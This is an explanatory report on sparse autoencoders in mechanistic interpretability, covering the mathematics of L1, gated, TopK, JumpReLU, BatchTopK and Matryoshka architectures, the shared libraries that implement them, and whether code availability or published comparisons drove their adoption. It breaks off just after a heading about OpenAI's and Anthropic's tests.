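# How shared code influenced which sparse autoencoder architectures and alternatives interpretability researchers adopted

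## Sparse autoencoders, their shared libraries and the question of what drove adoption

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by examining its internal parts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of the method, all but one from 2024 or later.

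The first sparse autoencoders for language models kept most features switched off with an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the features' total strength. Between 2024 and 2026 researchers moved to newer versions (gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), which differ in how they select or arrange the active features. A few shared code libraries offer most of them. Published tests may have persuaded researchers that the newer versions were better, or researchers may have used whichever were easiest to install and run. If they chose for convenience, some good methods may have gone untried because nobody had written usable code for them.

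### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of $d$ numbers for each token, called the activation vector $x$. In Pythia-70M, a small public model that several early experiments used, $d$ is 512.

Reading an activation neuron by neuron mostly fails, even at the layers where each entry is the output of one neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that one neuron in a one-layer language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher learns very little from knowing that such a neuron is active.

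The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, shared across many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because these directions are not all at right angles, one active feature looks like the faint presence of its neighbours, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm when few features are active together, and a space with many dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular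 directions. They said it was unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show why such crowded storage can still be readable. Red, green and blue are three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and mixing colours means adding their arrows. A dark red, made of one third red alone, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue lands there too, because the green and blue arrows together cancel two thirds of the red, so the point alone doesn't show which colour was mixed. But if a mixture may contain at most two of the three colours, salmon is ruled out and each point matches only one mixture.

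### From dictionary learning to the sparse autoencoder

If a language model stores features this way, each activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx Df$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary, a matrix with one column per direction, and $f$ is the list of weights, nearly all of them zero. $D$ has more columns than $x$ has entries, often many times more. Dictionary learning is the task of finding both $D$ and the weights from a large sample of activations, without knowing in advance what any direction means.

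Much of the difficulty is in working out which few columns of $D$ make up a given $x$, even when $D$ is known. With 4,096 columns and ten of them active, there are more than $10^{29}$ possible sets, and the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Classical solvers therefore approximate, some by relaxing the problem into an easier one and others by picking columns greedily. They usually take several steps and start again for each activation.

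A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with one learned pass. It has a single wide hidden layer, whose units are the latents, and its encoder computes all their values at once. In the original version, which Bricken and colleagues used,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_d$ from the activation, multiplies by the matrix $W_e$ and adds a second offset $b_e$. The ReLU function then turns every negative number into zero, so each latent is either silent or positive. The matrix $W_d$ plays the part of the dictionary $D$: its columns, weighted by $f$, add up to the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise, on average over many activations,

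$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$$

The first term grows with the error in $\hat{x}$. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher sets.

Halving every latent value and doubling the length of every column halves the penalty without changing $\hat{x}$. Researchers commonly prevent this rescaling by holding each column at length one. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which is harder to remove. If a single latent should have the value $a$, minimising $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, so even a correctly identified feature comes out too weak. Researchers designed several newer architectures to correct this.

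Bricken and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried several classical solvers before choosing the autoencoder. An autoencoder could handle the 8 billion activations they wanted to train on, and they worried that an iterative solver might be "too strong", recovering features that the language model itself cannot access. The second reason is a conjecture about what should count as a feature, and neither reason ranks the methods by measured performance. Still, a lack of code cannot explain this first choice, because they had already run the solvers. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, using one matrix as the encoder and its transpose as the decoder, and they published their code.

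The encoder is fast, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that one encoder shared by all activations can produce worse weights than a separate search for each activation would.

Researchers usually report two numbers for a trained autoencoder. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and reconstruction is how closely $\hat{x}$ matches $x$, often given as mean squared error. Lowering L0 tends to make reconstruction worse. *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (Marks and Mueller, 2023) describes two L1 autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia-70M. One had 8,192 latents, an L0 of about 175 and an error of 0.018. The other had 32,768 latents and three times the L1 penalty. Its L0 was about 40 and its error 0.044, and it preserved less of the model's ability to predict text. Marks and Mueller thought its features looked more interpretable, though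 they found it hard to tell. Comparisons of reconstruction between architectures therefore need roughly equal L0, and even then they may miss what interpretability researchers care about.

### The shared libraries

Four libraries supply ready code, meaning maintained and documented implementations that a researcher can run without rewriting the method.

SAELens is a library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, and for loading ones others have trained. It works with any PyTorch model. Joseph Bloom and David Chanin have maintained it, with Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong as co-authors, and Decode Research hosts it.

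The *dictionary_learning* repository, by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, began as the training code behind the Pythia release. It suits people who want to change the method, because they can write a new type of autoencoder in one file of about 350 lines. The repository has offered eight tested types, with BatchTopK as the recommended default. Training six autoencoders of about 16,000 latents each on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, costs roughly $1.20 in computing time.

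EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a library for training k-sparse autoencoders, which keep a fixed number $k$ of latents active per token. The developers describe it on the project page, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, as a lean library that follows OpenAI's TopK recipe and can handle very large models because it computes activations during training instead of storing them. They regard TopK as a clear improvement on the older L1 method and do not plan to support L1, so users cannot choose it in this library.

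*Overcomplete*, by Thomas Fel at Harvard's Kempner Institute, is a library for researchers who study vision models. It has several autoencoders but, unlike the other libraries, also includes non-negative matrix factorisation and two variants, which find a dictionary by direct optimisation. For work on language models, Fel refers readers to Sparsify, SAELens and OpenAI's code.

Many researchers never train an autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues found many studies that edit a model's behaviour or build a system with a dictionary somebody else had trained. Whoever trained the dictionary had already chosen its architecture, so counting the papers that use an architecture overstates how many researchers chose it.

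### Hooker's argument about tools and ideas

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available software and hardware, not because it is better than the alternatives. She calls this a hardware lottery. She does not claim that the winning ideas are bad, and she says she is not trying to persuade anyone to give up on deep neural networks.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that succeeded late because of hardware. Most of the algorithms existed decades before researchers took the approach seriously, and in her account the delay came largely from processors that were poor at multiplying matrices. Graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games and film, turned out to be good at it. She argues that software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, students of AI were expected to master LISP or Prolog, languages that handle logical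 rules well, while people who built neural networks mostly wrote in low-level languages such as C++. Hooker concludes that the long popularity of rule-based AI is hard to separate from how well it fitted the tools available. She also concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, which is a weakness of any such argument.

Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, whereas a competent programmer might add a missing type of autoencoder in a few hundred lines of code. A fast GPU version of an iterative solver would probably take more. Missing code could therefore plausibly delay a new autoencoder by months, but it is unlikely to explain many years of neglect.

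### Rival explanations and their predictions

At least four things besides ready-made code could explain which architectures researchers adopted. One is evidence that some architectures perform better than others. In the forum discussion of OpenAI's paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a member of the team wrote that TopK had been consistently better than every alternative they tried in very extensive small-scale experiments. But such evidence could have guided the whole field only if the tests can tell architectures apart, and that is uncertain. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, point out that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports the results of running each test in a standard benchmark five times on one autoencoder with different random seeds. Some scores,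 including those for sparse probing (classifying a known concept from a few latents), were steady, but others were too noisy to compare single runs.

Ease of training could also explain adoption, since people may keep the method that works on the first attempt. A third possible explanation is that autoencoders suit GPUs. An encoder pass is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do fast, while a solver has to repeat its steps. This could explain why researchers chose autoencoders over solvers, but much less about why they chose one autoencoder over another. Finally, researchers may follow large laboratories. Marks and Mueller wrote their code to follow Anthropic's recipe, and EleutherAI wrote its trainer to follow OpenAI's.

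| Explanation | When use of a method rises | Method with good evidence but no code | Method with code but weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready code | After a shared library adds it, however old the paper | Stays unused until someone implements it | Spreads anyway, above all as a default |
| Comparative evidence | After a published comparison; library support follows demand | Researchers write their own version | Sits unused in the library |
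| Ease of training | When a recipe appears that works without much tuning | Spreads if it is simple to rewrite and stable | Spreads if it trains reliably |
| Fit with GPUs | When a fast GPU version exists | Spreads if it needs one pass, stalls if it needs many steps | Gets a trial if it is fast |
| Large laboratories' example | After a laboratory publishes it or releases trained autoencoders | Outsiders rebuild a laboratory's method and pass over a small group's | Spreads if a laboratory uses it |

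According to the post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, Anthropic described a new way to train JumpReLU autoencoders without sample code or benchmarks, and the community "basically shrugged and ignored it". A large laboratory's example was not enough to get the method adopted, but because both code and benchmarks were missing, this case doesn't show which of them mattered. Available code doesn't fully explain adoption either. Two shared libraries already included Google DeepMind's original JumpReLU method, but according to the same post, most practitioners still preferred BatchTopK, which was much easier to train and had an equal reputation for quality.

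Marks and Mueller's first release included an option to replace the L1 penalty with one based on entropy. This option seemed to produce latents that either never fired or fired on nearly every input, and none of the architectures that later spread uses it. Because it failed so plainly, it is little evidence about whether a library's default might influence the choice between methods that perform similarly.

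Evidence and adoption also affect each other. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how a class of models that gains recognition attracts follow-up work and tuning, which improve its results. An architecture that spread early because it was convenient could therefore lead the comparisons a year later, and its published scores would look like the cause of its adoption.

No published study appears to have measured how much the availability of code influenced the choice of autoencoder architecture. Papers with open repositories tend to get more citations, but researchers who expect attention may also put more effort into their code. Lamsiyah and colleagues recorded details of each of the 138 studies they covered, including the dictionary design, the use of the features, the task, the model and the baseline. They did not record which library the researchers used or whether code was available.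 A direct measurement would need both, along with the dates when each library added each architecture.

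## How the newer autoencoders work and what each takes to implement

The newer architectures all keep the original decoder and minimise reconstruction error. They differ in how the encoder switches latents off and in the other terms in the training loss. Someone with a working L1 training script can add some of them by changing a few lines, while others need a second encoder path or a hand-written gradient. Even if they all performed equally well, the ones that are quick to add and easy to tune would probably spread further.

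### Why an L1 penalty makes latents too weak

L1 training gives a latent that should have the value $x$ only $f = x - \lambda/2$. This value minimizes the loss $(x - f)^2 + \lambda f$, whose derivative, $-2(x - f) + \lambda$, is zero there. With $x = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the latent comes out at 2.5. The squared error is then 0.25 and the penalty is 2.5, for a total loss of 2.75, compared with 3 for the correct value, which has no error but a penalty of 3.

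Every active latent loses the same $\lambda/2$, so weaker features lose a larger share of their value. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 3 loses a sixth, a feature of strength 1 loses half, and a feature of strength 0.5 or less disappears.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this shrinkage on real models. They computed $\gamma$, the number that brings an autoencoder's reconstructions closest to the originals when the reconstructions are divided by it. A $\gamma$ of 1 means no shrinkage. On one attention layer of Pythia-2.8B, $\gamma$ was 0.81 for an L1 autoencoder and 0.99 for a gated one, each averaging 20.8 active latents.

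One fix for shrinkage is to scale the latents back up after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this by freezing the directions of an L1 autoencoder and training only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap in reconstruction between the L1 and gated autoencoders. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports a similar test, in which recomputing the best values for the active latents closed only part of the gap to TopK. The L1 penalty therefore seems to harm the learned directions as well as the values, so a full fix has to change the training.

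The encoder computes a number for each latent, called its pre-activation. ReLU causes a further problem because it uses a single cut-off both to determine whether the latent is active and to set its value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up feature. When the feature is absent, interference from other features scatters the pre-activation around 0, and when it is present, the pre-activation is near 2. A cut-off at 1 separates the two cases fairly well. But a ReLU can only cut at 1 by subtracting 1 from every pre-activation, which reduces 2 to 1. Doubling the result restores the 2 but turns 1.5 into 1 and 3 into 4. A function with a separate threshold can discard everything below 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

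### Gated autoencoders

A gated autoencoder gives each job its own path through the encoder:

$$f = \mathbb{1}\big[W_g(x - b_d) + b_g > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_m(x - b_d) + b_m\big)$$

The first factor, the gate, is 1 for active latents and 0 for the others. The second factor estimates the active latents' values, and $\odot$ multiplies the two factors entry by entry. Learning a full second matrix would double the encoder's size, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compute each row of $W_m$ by multiplying the matching row of $W_g$ by a learned positive number $e^{r_i}$. A gated autoencoder then has only two more parameters per latent than an L1 autoencoder.

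The gate is a step function, and its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Ordinary training by gradients therefore cannot adjust it. The gated loss works around this by using the gate's pre-activations, $\pi_g = W_g(x - b_d) + b_g$, before the step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_g)\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_g))\|_2^2$$

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the estimated values. On its own, the penalty would close every gate. The third loss term prevents this by training the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct the activation as well. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it cannot alter the dictionary.

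To convert an L1 script, a programmer has to add the second path and its parameters, move the penalty, run the decoder a second time and block the gradient at the frozen copy. The paper includes pseudocode for all of this. Forgetting to block the gradient would produce no error message, but the autoencoder would be somewhat worse, as the paper's experiment with an unfrozen decoder showed. Each training step needs 50% more computation, but total training time rises by less because much of it is spent producing the language model's activations.

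Tuning is no easier than before, because the user still has to search for a $\lambda$ that gives the desired L0. The original recipe also re-initialises dead latents (those that have stopped firing) at intervals during training, which was found to make this search harder.

### TopK autoencoders

TopK drops the penalty altogether. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero:

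$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big)$$

The main loss is the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. L0 equals $k$, so the user sets it directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. Shrinkage also disappears, because no penalty pushes the activations toward zero.

Gradients pass through the selected latents as usual, so the rule needs no special treatment in PyTorch or a similar framework. Latents outside the top $k$ receive no gradient, however, and one that stays outside for long enough may never return. In OpenAI's tests up to 90% of latents died when nothing was done about it. The team used two remedies. They started each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and they added an auxiliary loss:

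$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

Here $e$ is the reconstruction error, and $\hat{e}$ approximates it using the strongest dead latents, typically 512 of them. A latent counts as dead after about 10 million tokens without firing. The auxiliary loss has a weight of about 1/32 in the total loss and adds roughly 10% to the compute. With both remedies, only 7% of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's largest autoencoder were dead.

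Adapting an L1 script mainly means adding one line for the new rule and deleting the penalty. The auxiliary loss takes more work, since the script has to track how long each latent has been inactive and compute a second reconstruction. OpenAI found that training was not very sensitive to the auxiliary settings, so the main choices are $k$ and the learning rate. OpenAI also needed special GPU code at 16 million latents, because training could be ten times slower without it, but few outside researchers work at that size.

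TopK gives every token exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated the token's activation is. The team acknowledged this as a weakness and thought it would be better to fix only the average number of latents per token.

### JumpReLU autoencoders

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. A pre-activation $z_i$ above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything lower becomes zero:

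$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A trained gated autoencoder computes the same kind of function. Its gate opens when the gate's pre-activation exceeds zero. Because the gate and value paths share their directions, this happens exactly when the value path's pre-activation exceeds the threshold $b_m - e^{r} b_g$. The two architectures can therefore represent nearly the same functions and differ mainly in how researchers train them.

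Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced Google DeepMind's original training method. Its loss penalises the number of active latents, $\|f\|_0$, and ignores their size:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_0$$

Lowering a latent's activation from 3 to 2.5 doesn't reduce this penalty, so the penalty causes no shrinkage. But it makes the thresholds hard to train, because moving a threshold slightly changes nothing for a given token unless a pre-activation lies right at the threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

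The solution is a straight-through estimator, a general trick for training through steps. The forward pass uses the real step. In the backward pass, the code substitutes an invented slope near the threshold:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{1}[z > \theta] \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) \;\to\; -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

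Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a $K$ that is 1 when $z$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold and 0 otherwise, so only pre-activations in that narrow window affect the threshold. They call the window's width, $\varepsilon$, the bandwidth.

The substitution may look arbitrary, but it estimates a real quantity. Although the loss on a single token jumps, the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly, because raising a threshold a little switches off a latent for only a few of them. The derivative of that average is

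$$\big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's column in the decoder. $I_i$ is the amount by which the squared error would grow if a latent right at its threshold switched off, and $\lambda$ is the penalty that switching it off would save. Where the latent is worth less than $\lambda$, training raises the threshold, and where it is worth more, training lowers it. The density $p_i(\theta_i)$ describes how often pre-activations fall there. No finite batch contains many that equal the threshold exactly, so the method counts those inside the window and divides by its width, much as a histogram does. A very narrow window catches too few and gives a noisy estimate, while a wide one includes tokens that say little about the threshold.

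A programmer who adds this to an L1 script must write two functions with custom gradients and introduce a threshold for every latent. It is easy to miss that the authors train the logarithm of each threshold, which keeps the threshold positive, and that they first apply a ReLU to the pre-activations. Without the ReLU, a threshold smaller than half the bandwidth would let negative pre-activations distort the gradient. Their paper includes pseudocode, which was corrected after Tom Conerly and Tom McGrath found errors in an earlier version.

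The user also has more to set: $\lambda$, the bandwidth, the starting thresholds and the number of steps over which the penalty reaches full strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that 0.001 for both the bandwidth and the starting thresholds worked across models and layers if the activations were first scaled to a standard size. The SAELens guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, however, describes JumpReLU as possibly better than BatchTopK but trickier to train, and recommends at least 2 billion tokens for Google DeepMind's original loss. (Anthropic's later variant is a bit easier to train but has more settings.) Both accounts may be right, because Google DeepMind trained on 8 billion tokens, and researchers with smaller budgets could meet problems that it did not.

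### BatchTopK and the switch to a fixed threshold

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps TopK's direct control of L0 but applies it to a whole batch instead of each token. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the encoder keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across all the tokens. Tokens still average $k$ active latents, but individual tokens can have more or fewer. In one of the paper's autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The loss, including the auxiliary term for dead latents, is the same as for TopK.

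In code, the difference from TopK is tiny: the script ranks all the numbers in the batch together instead of ranking each row. But the rule also makes the result for one token depend on the other tokens in its batch, which would be awkward for anyone studying a single sentence. After training, the authors therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold. They record the smallest positive value that survives in each of several batches and take the average:

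$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{f_{ij}(X) : f_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

From then on, the autoencoder uses the JumpReLU rule with this one threshold for all latents, whereas an autoencoder trained with JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

The rules are similar, as a small example shows. Suppose an encoder with four latents computes the pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5) for token A and (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for token B.

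| Rule | Token A | Token B | Latents active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 7 |
| ReLU, all pre-activations lowered by 0.35 | 2.65, 0.85, 0.05, 0 | 0.55, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 4 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.35 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |

TopK keeps two latents per token, so it discards token A's 0.4 and keeps token B's smaller 0.3. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across the whole batch, which are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. JumpReLU keeps every value above 0.35, which selects the same four and leaves them unchanged. Subtracting 0.35 from the pre-activations before a plain ReLU also selects those four, but makes each one 0.35 too small.

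If token B had instead been (2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.8), the four largest numbers in the batch would have been 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2. BatchTopK would then have dropped token A's 0.4, even though token A had not changed. A fixed threshold of 0.35 keeps the 0.4 in either batch.

The example also shows why JumpReLU thresholds can be slow to train. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the window around 0.35 runs from 0.25 to 0.45, so only token A's 0.4 and token B's 0.3 would affect any threshold. With a bandwidth of 0.001, none of the eight numbers would. This may be partly why the original method needs so many tokens.

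JumpReLU's penalty also takes longer to set than $k$. Bussmann and colleagues wanted JumpReLU autoencoders with an L0 near 16, 32 and 64, to compare with their own. On GPT-2 Small they used penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008, and on Gemma-2-2B 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. A value that suited one model could be five times too small for the other. They call the inability to specify L0 a major drawback of JumpReLU, but that is true only of its standard loss. *Jumping Ahead* also describes a version that replaces the penalty with

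$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|f\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

where the user chooses the target. In a test on one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the trained autoencoders came out close to their targets, with about the same reconstruction as under the standard loss. The alternative removes one search, though the custom gradients and the bandwidth remain.

SAELens converts every BatchTopK autoencoder to JumpReLU form, with a fixed threshold, when saving it. Counting published autoencoders by activation rule would therefore overstate how many were trained with Google DeepMind's JumpReLU method.

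### Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders address feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) found a clear case in a small model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because another latent did.

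Any pressure towards fewer active latents encourages this. The autoencoder could represent a token such as "Lily" with one latent for female words and another for the name, but a single latent whose direction combines both reconstructs the token just as well with a lower L0. A researcher who relies on the female-words latent will then miss every "Lily".

A Matryoshka autoencoder, which gets its name from Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents and requires several groups of them to work alone. For a list of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors obtained with only the first $m$ latents:

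$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The Gemma-2-2B autoencoder had 65,536 latents, with cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and the full set. If the latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "Lily" comes later, the smallest group has to reconstruct "Lily" tokens without the specific latent. The general latent then reduces the error by firing on those tokens, so training no longer favors keeping it inactive on them.

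Only the loss changes, so the method works with different activation rules. The Gemma-2-2B experiments used BatchTopK, and a toy experiment used an ordinary ReLU with an L1 penalty. A programmer starting from a BatchTopK script needs only a short loop that adds each group's contribution to the running reconstruction and records the error. The paper includes a listing of about 20 lines. Training took about 50% longer with five groups.

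However, the user also has to choose how many groups to have, how large to make them, and whether to fix the sizes or draw them at random for each batch. Fixed sizes did slightly better on Gemma-2-2B. Decode Research warns against making the inner groups very narrow because this worsens feature hedging, in which an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features into a single latent.

The original Matryoshka version took its auxiliary loss unchanged from TopK, so all dead latents learned from the error left by the full autoencoder. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) explains why this suits Matryoshka poorly. A dead latent among the first 128, say, should help reduce the much larger error that those 128 leave behind. Computing a separate auxiliary loss for each group gave better results, especially at low L0. Comparisons that used the original version may therefore have understated what Matryoshka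 autoencoders can do, at least at low L0, though the evidence comes from a benchmark built on synthetic data.

### How much work each architecture takes

| Architecture | Changes to an L1 training script | How the user sets L0 | Other settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | Second encoder path; penalty moved to the gate; extra loss with a frozen decoder | Search over $\lambda$ | Learning rate; when to re-initialise dead latents |
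| TopK | One line for the rule; no penalty; auxiliary loss for dead latents | Choose $k$ | Auxiliary loss, which rarely needs changing |
| JumpReLU (original method) | A threshold per latent; two custom gradients; a penalty on the number of active latents | Search over $\lambda$, or use the target version of the loss | Bandwidth, starting thresholds, warm-up, scaling of activations |
| BatchTopK | As TopK, but ranking the whole batch; a threshold estimate for use after training | Choose the average $k$ | As TopK |
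| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK, plus a loop over groups in the loss | Choose the average $k$ | Number and sizes of groups |

If the evidence for all five autoencoders were equally strong, convenience alone would favour TopK and BatchTopK. Researchers who already had BatchTopK running could easily add Matryoshka, but mainly those who cared enough about absorption to accept slower training would do so. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders would be the hardest to adopt outside Google DeepMind, which invented them, because outsiders had to turn the pseudocode in its two papers into a working script. The teams behind TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka published code that runs.

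A shared library saves researchers most of the coding but much less of the tuning. A SAELens user can switch from BatchTopK to JumpReLU by naming a different configuration, but still has to find a good penalty and bandwidth. This remaining work is consistent with the preference for BatchTopK among practitioners whose libraries offered both.

### The precursors from 2013 and 2019

Two of the activation rules are much older than their use on language models. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, first posted in 2013, kept the $k$ largest hidden units and set the others to zero, as TopK does. They tested the method on small images, including handwritten digits and photographs of toys. They also ran into dead units, and dealt with them by lowering $k$ over the first half of training, for example from 100 to 15. The method needed only matrix multiplication and sorting, and they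 ran it on a single consumer graphics card with a public GPU library.

The groups that introduced L1 autoencoders for language models in 2023 could therefore have used TopK from the start. The rule takes one line of code, and hardware was not an obstacle. OpenAI published its TopK paper in 2024, crediting Makhzani and Frey with the idea. That was more than ten years after their original work, but interpretability researchers can be faulted at most for the delay of less than a year after the first L1 autoencoders on language models attracted wide interest.

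JumpReLU has a less direct history. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, proposed the function as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to fool a classifier. They took trained image classifiers, replaced each ReLU with JumpReLU and picked one jump size that balanced accuracy against robustness. They did not retrain the networks, so they did not need a gradient at the threshold. JumpReLU autoencoders use the same formula, but the 2019 code would not have helped anyone learn a separate threshold for each of 100,000 latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this in 2024 by training the thresholds with straight-through estimators, a technique named in 2013. They note that the function had appeared before 2019 under the name TRec.

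Researchers began to worry about shrinkage in early 2024. In their paper on gated autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey with drawing attention to it that February. They also report that Glen Taggart, working in parallel, had obtained early improvements from a similar jump in the activation function. Two separate efforts so soon after the problem became known suggest that researchers had lacked a reason to try thresholds more than they had lacked code for them.

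## Head-to-head experiments published with the new architectures

Between April 2024 and March 2025, researchers published seven comparisons relevant to the move away from the L1 penalty. In five of them, the experimenters had invented the architecture that performed best. Together, the papers gave readers strong evidence on whether to give up L1, but weak evidence on which newer architecture to use instead.

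Most of the comparisons hold L0 equal and measure either squared error or the effect on the language model's predictions. For the second measure, researchers replace the original activation with the autoencoder's output, run the rest of the language model, and record how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report this as loss recovered, a score that is 100% if the predictions get no worse and 0% if they get as much worse as they would from replacing the activation with zeros.

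### Gated autoencoders against L1

The gated paper came first, in April 2024. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared their new architecture with L1 autoencoders on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and the single-layer GELU-1L. Most of the gated autoencoders had 131,072 latents. Because a gated training step takes more compute, the team gave the L1 autoencoders 50% more latents. Each run used between 1.2 and 1.6 billion activations.

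At a given L0, the gated sparse autoencoder recovered more of the loss than the L1 version at all 15 sites tested in Pythia-2.8B and at nearly all of those tested in Gemma-7B. At many sites, it needed only half as many active latents to recover the same share.

The L1 autoencoders had the advantage in width, but they had no threshold, so many of their latents fired very weakly, which raised L0 and added little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these latents after training, which takes little compute, might have closed some of the gap. They also replaced both encoders with the same iterative solver. The best L1 dictionary, from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 99, then did nearly as well as the best gated one. So L1 training could find good directions if the penalty was weak, and much of the gated version's lead probably came from its encoder.

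In a forum post announcing the paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that their team now preferred gated autoencoders, and invited others to adopt them or argue against doing so. Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's TopK paper, questioned the use of loss recovered as a metric. It compares a reconstruction with replacing the activation with zeros, which damages the model's predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. His team's paper later reported that, with its largest autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this metric but predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

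Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the gated paper, agreed that zeros were a poor baseline but replied that this could not change which architecture scored higher, since both were on the same scale. He was right about the ranking, so Gao's objection matters more to anyone who took a score above 90% to mean that either kind of autoencoder had captured nearly everything.

### OpenAI's test and Anthropic's replication

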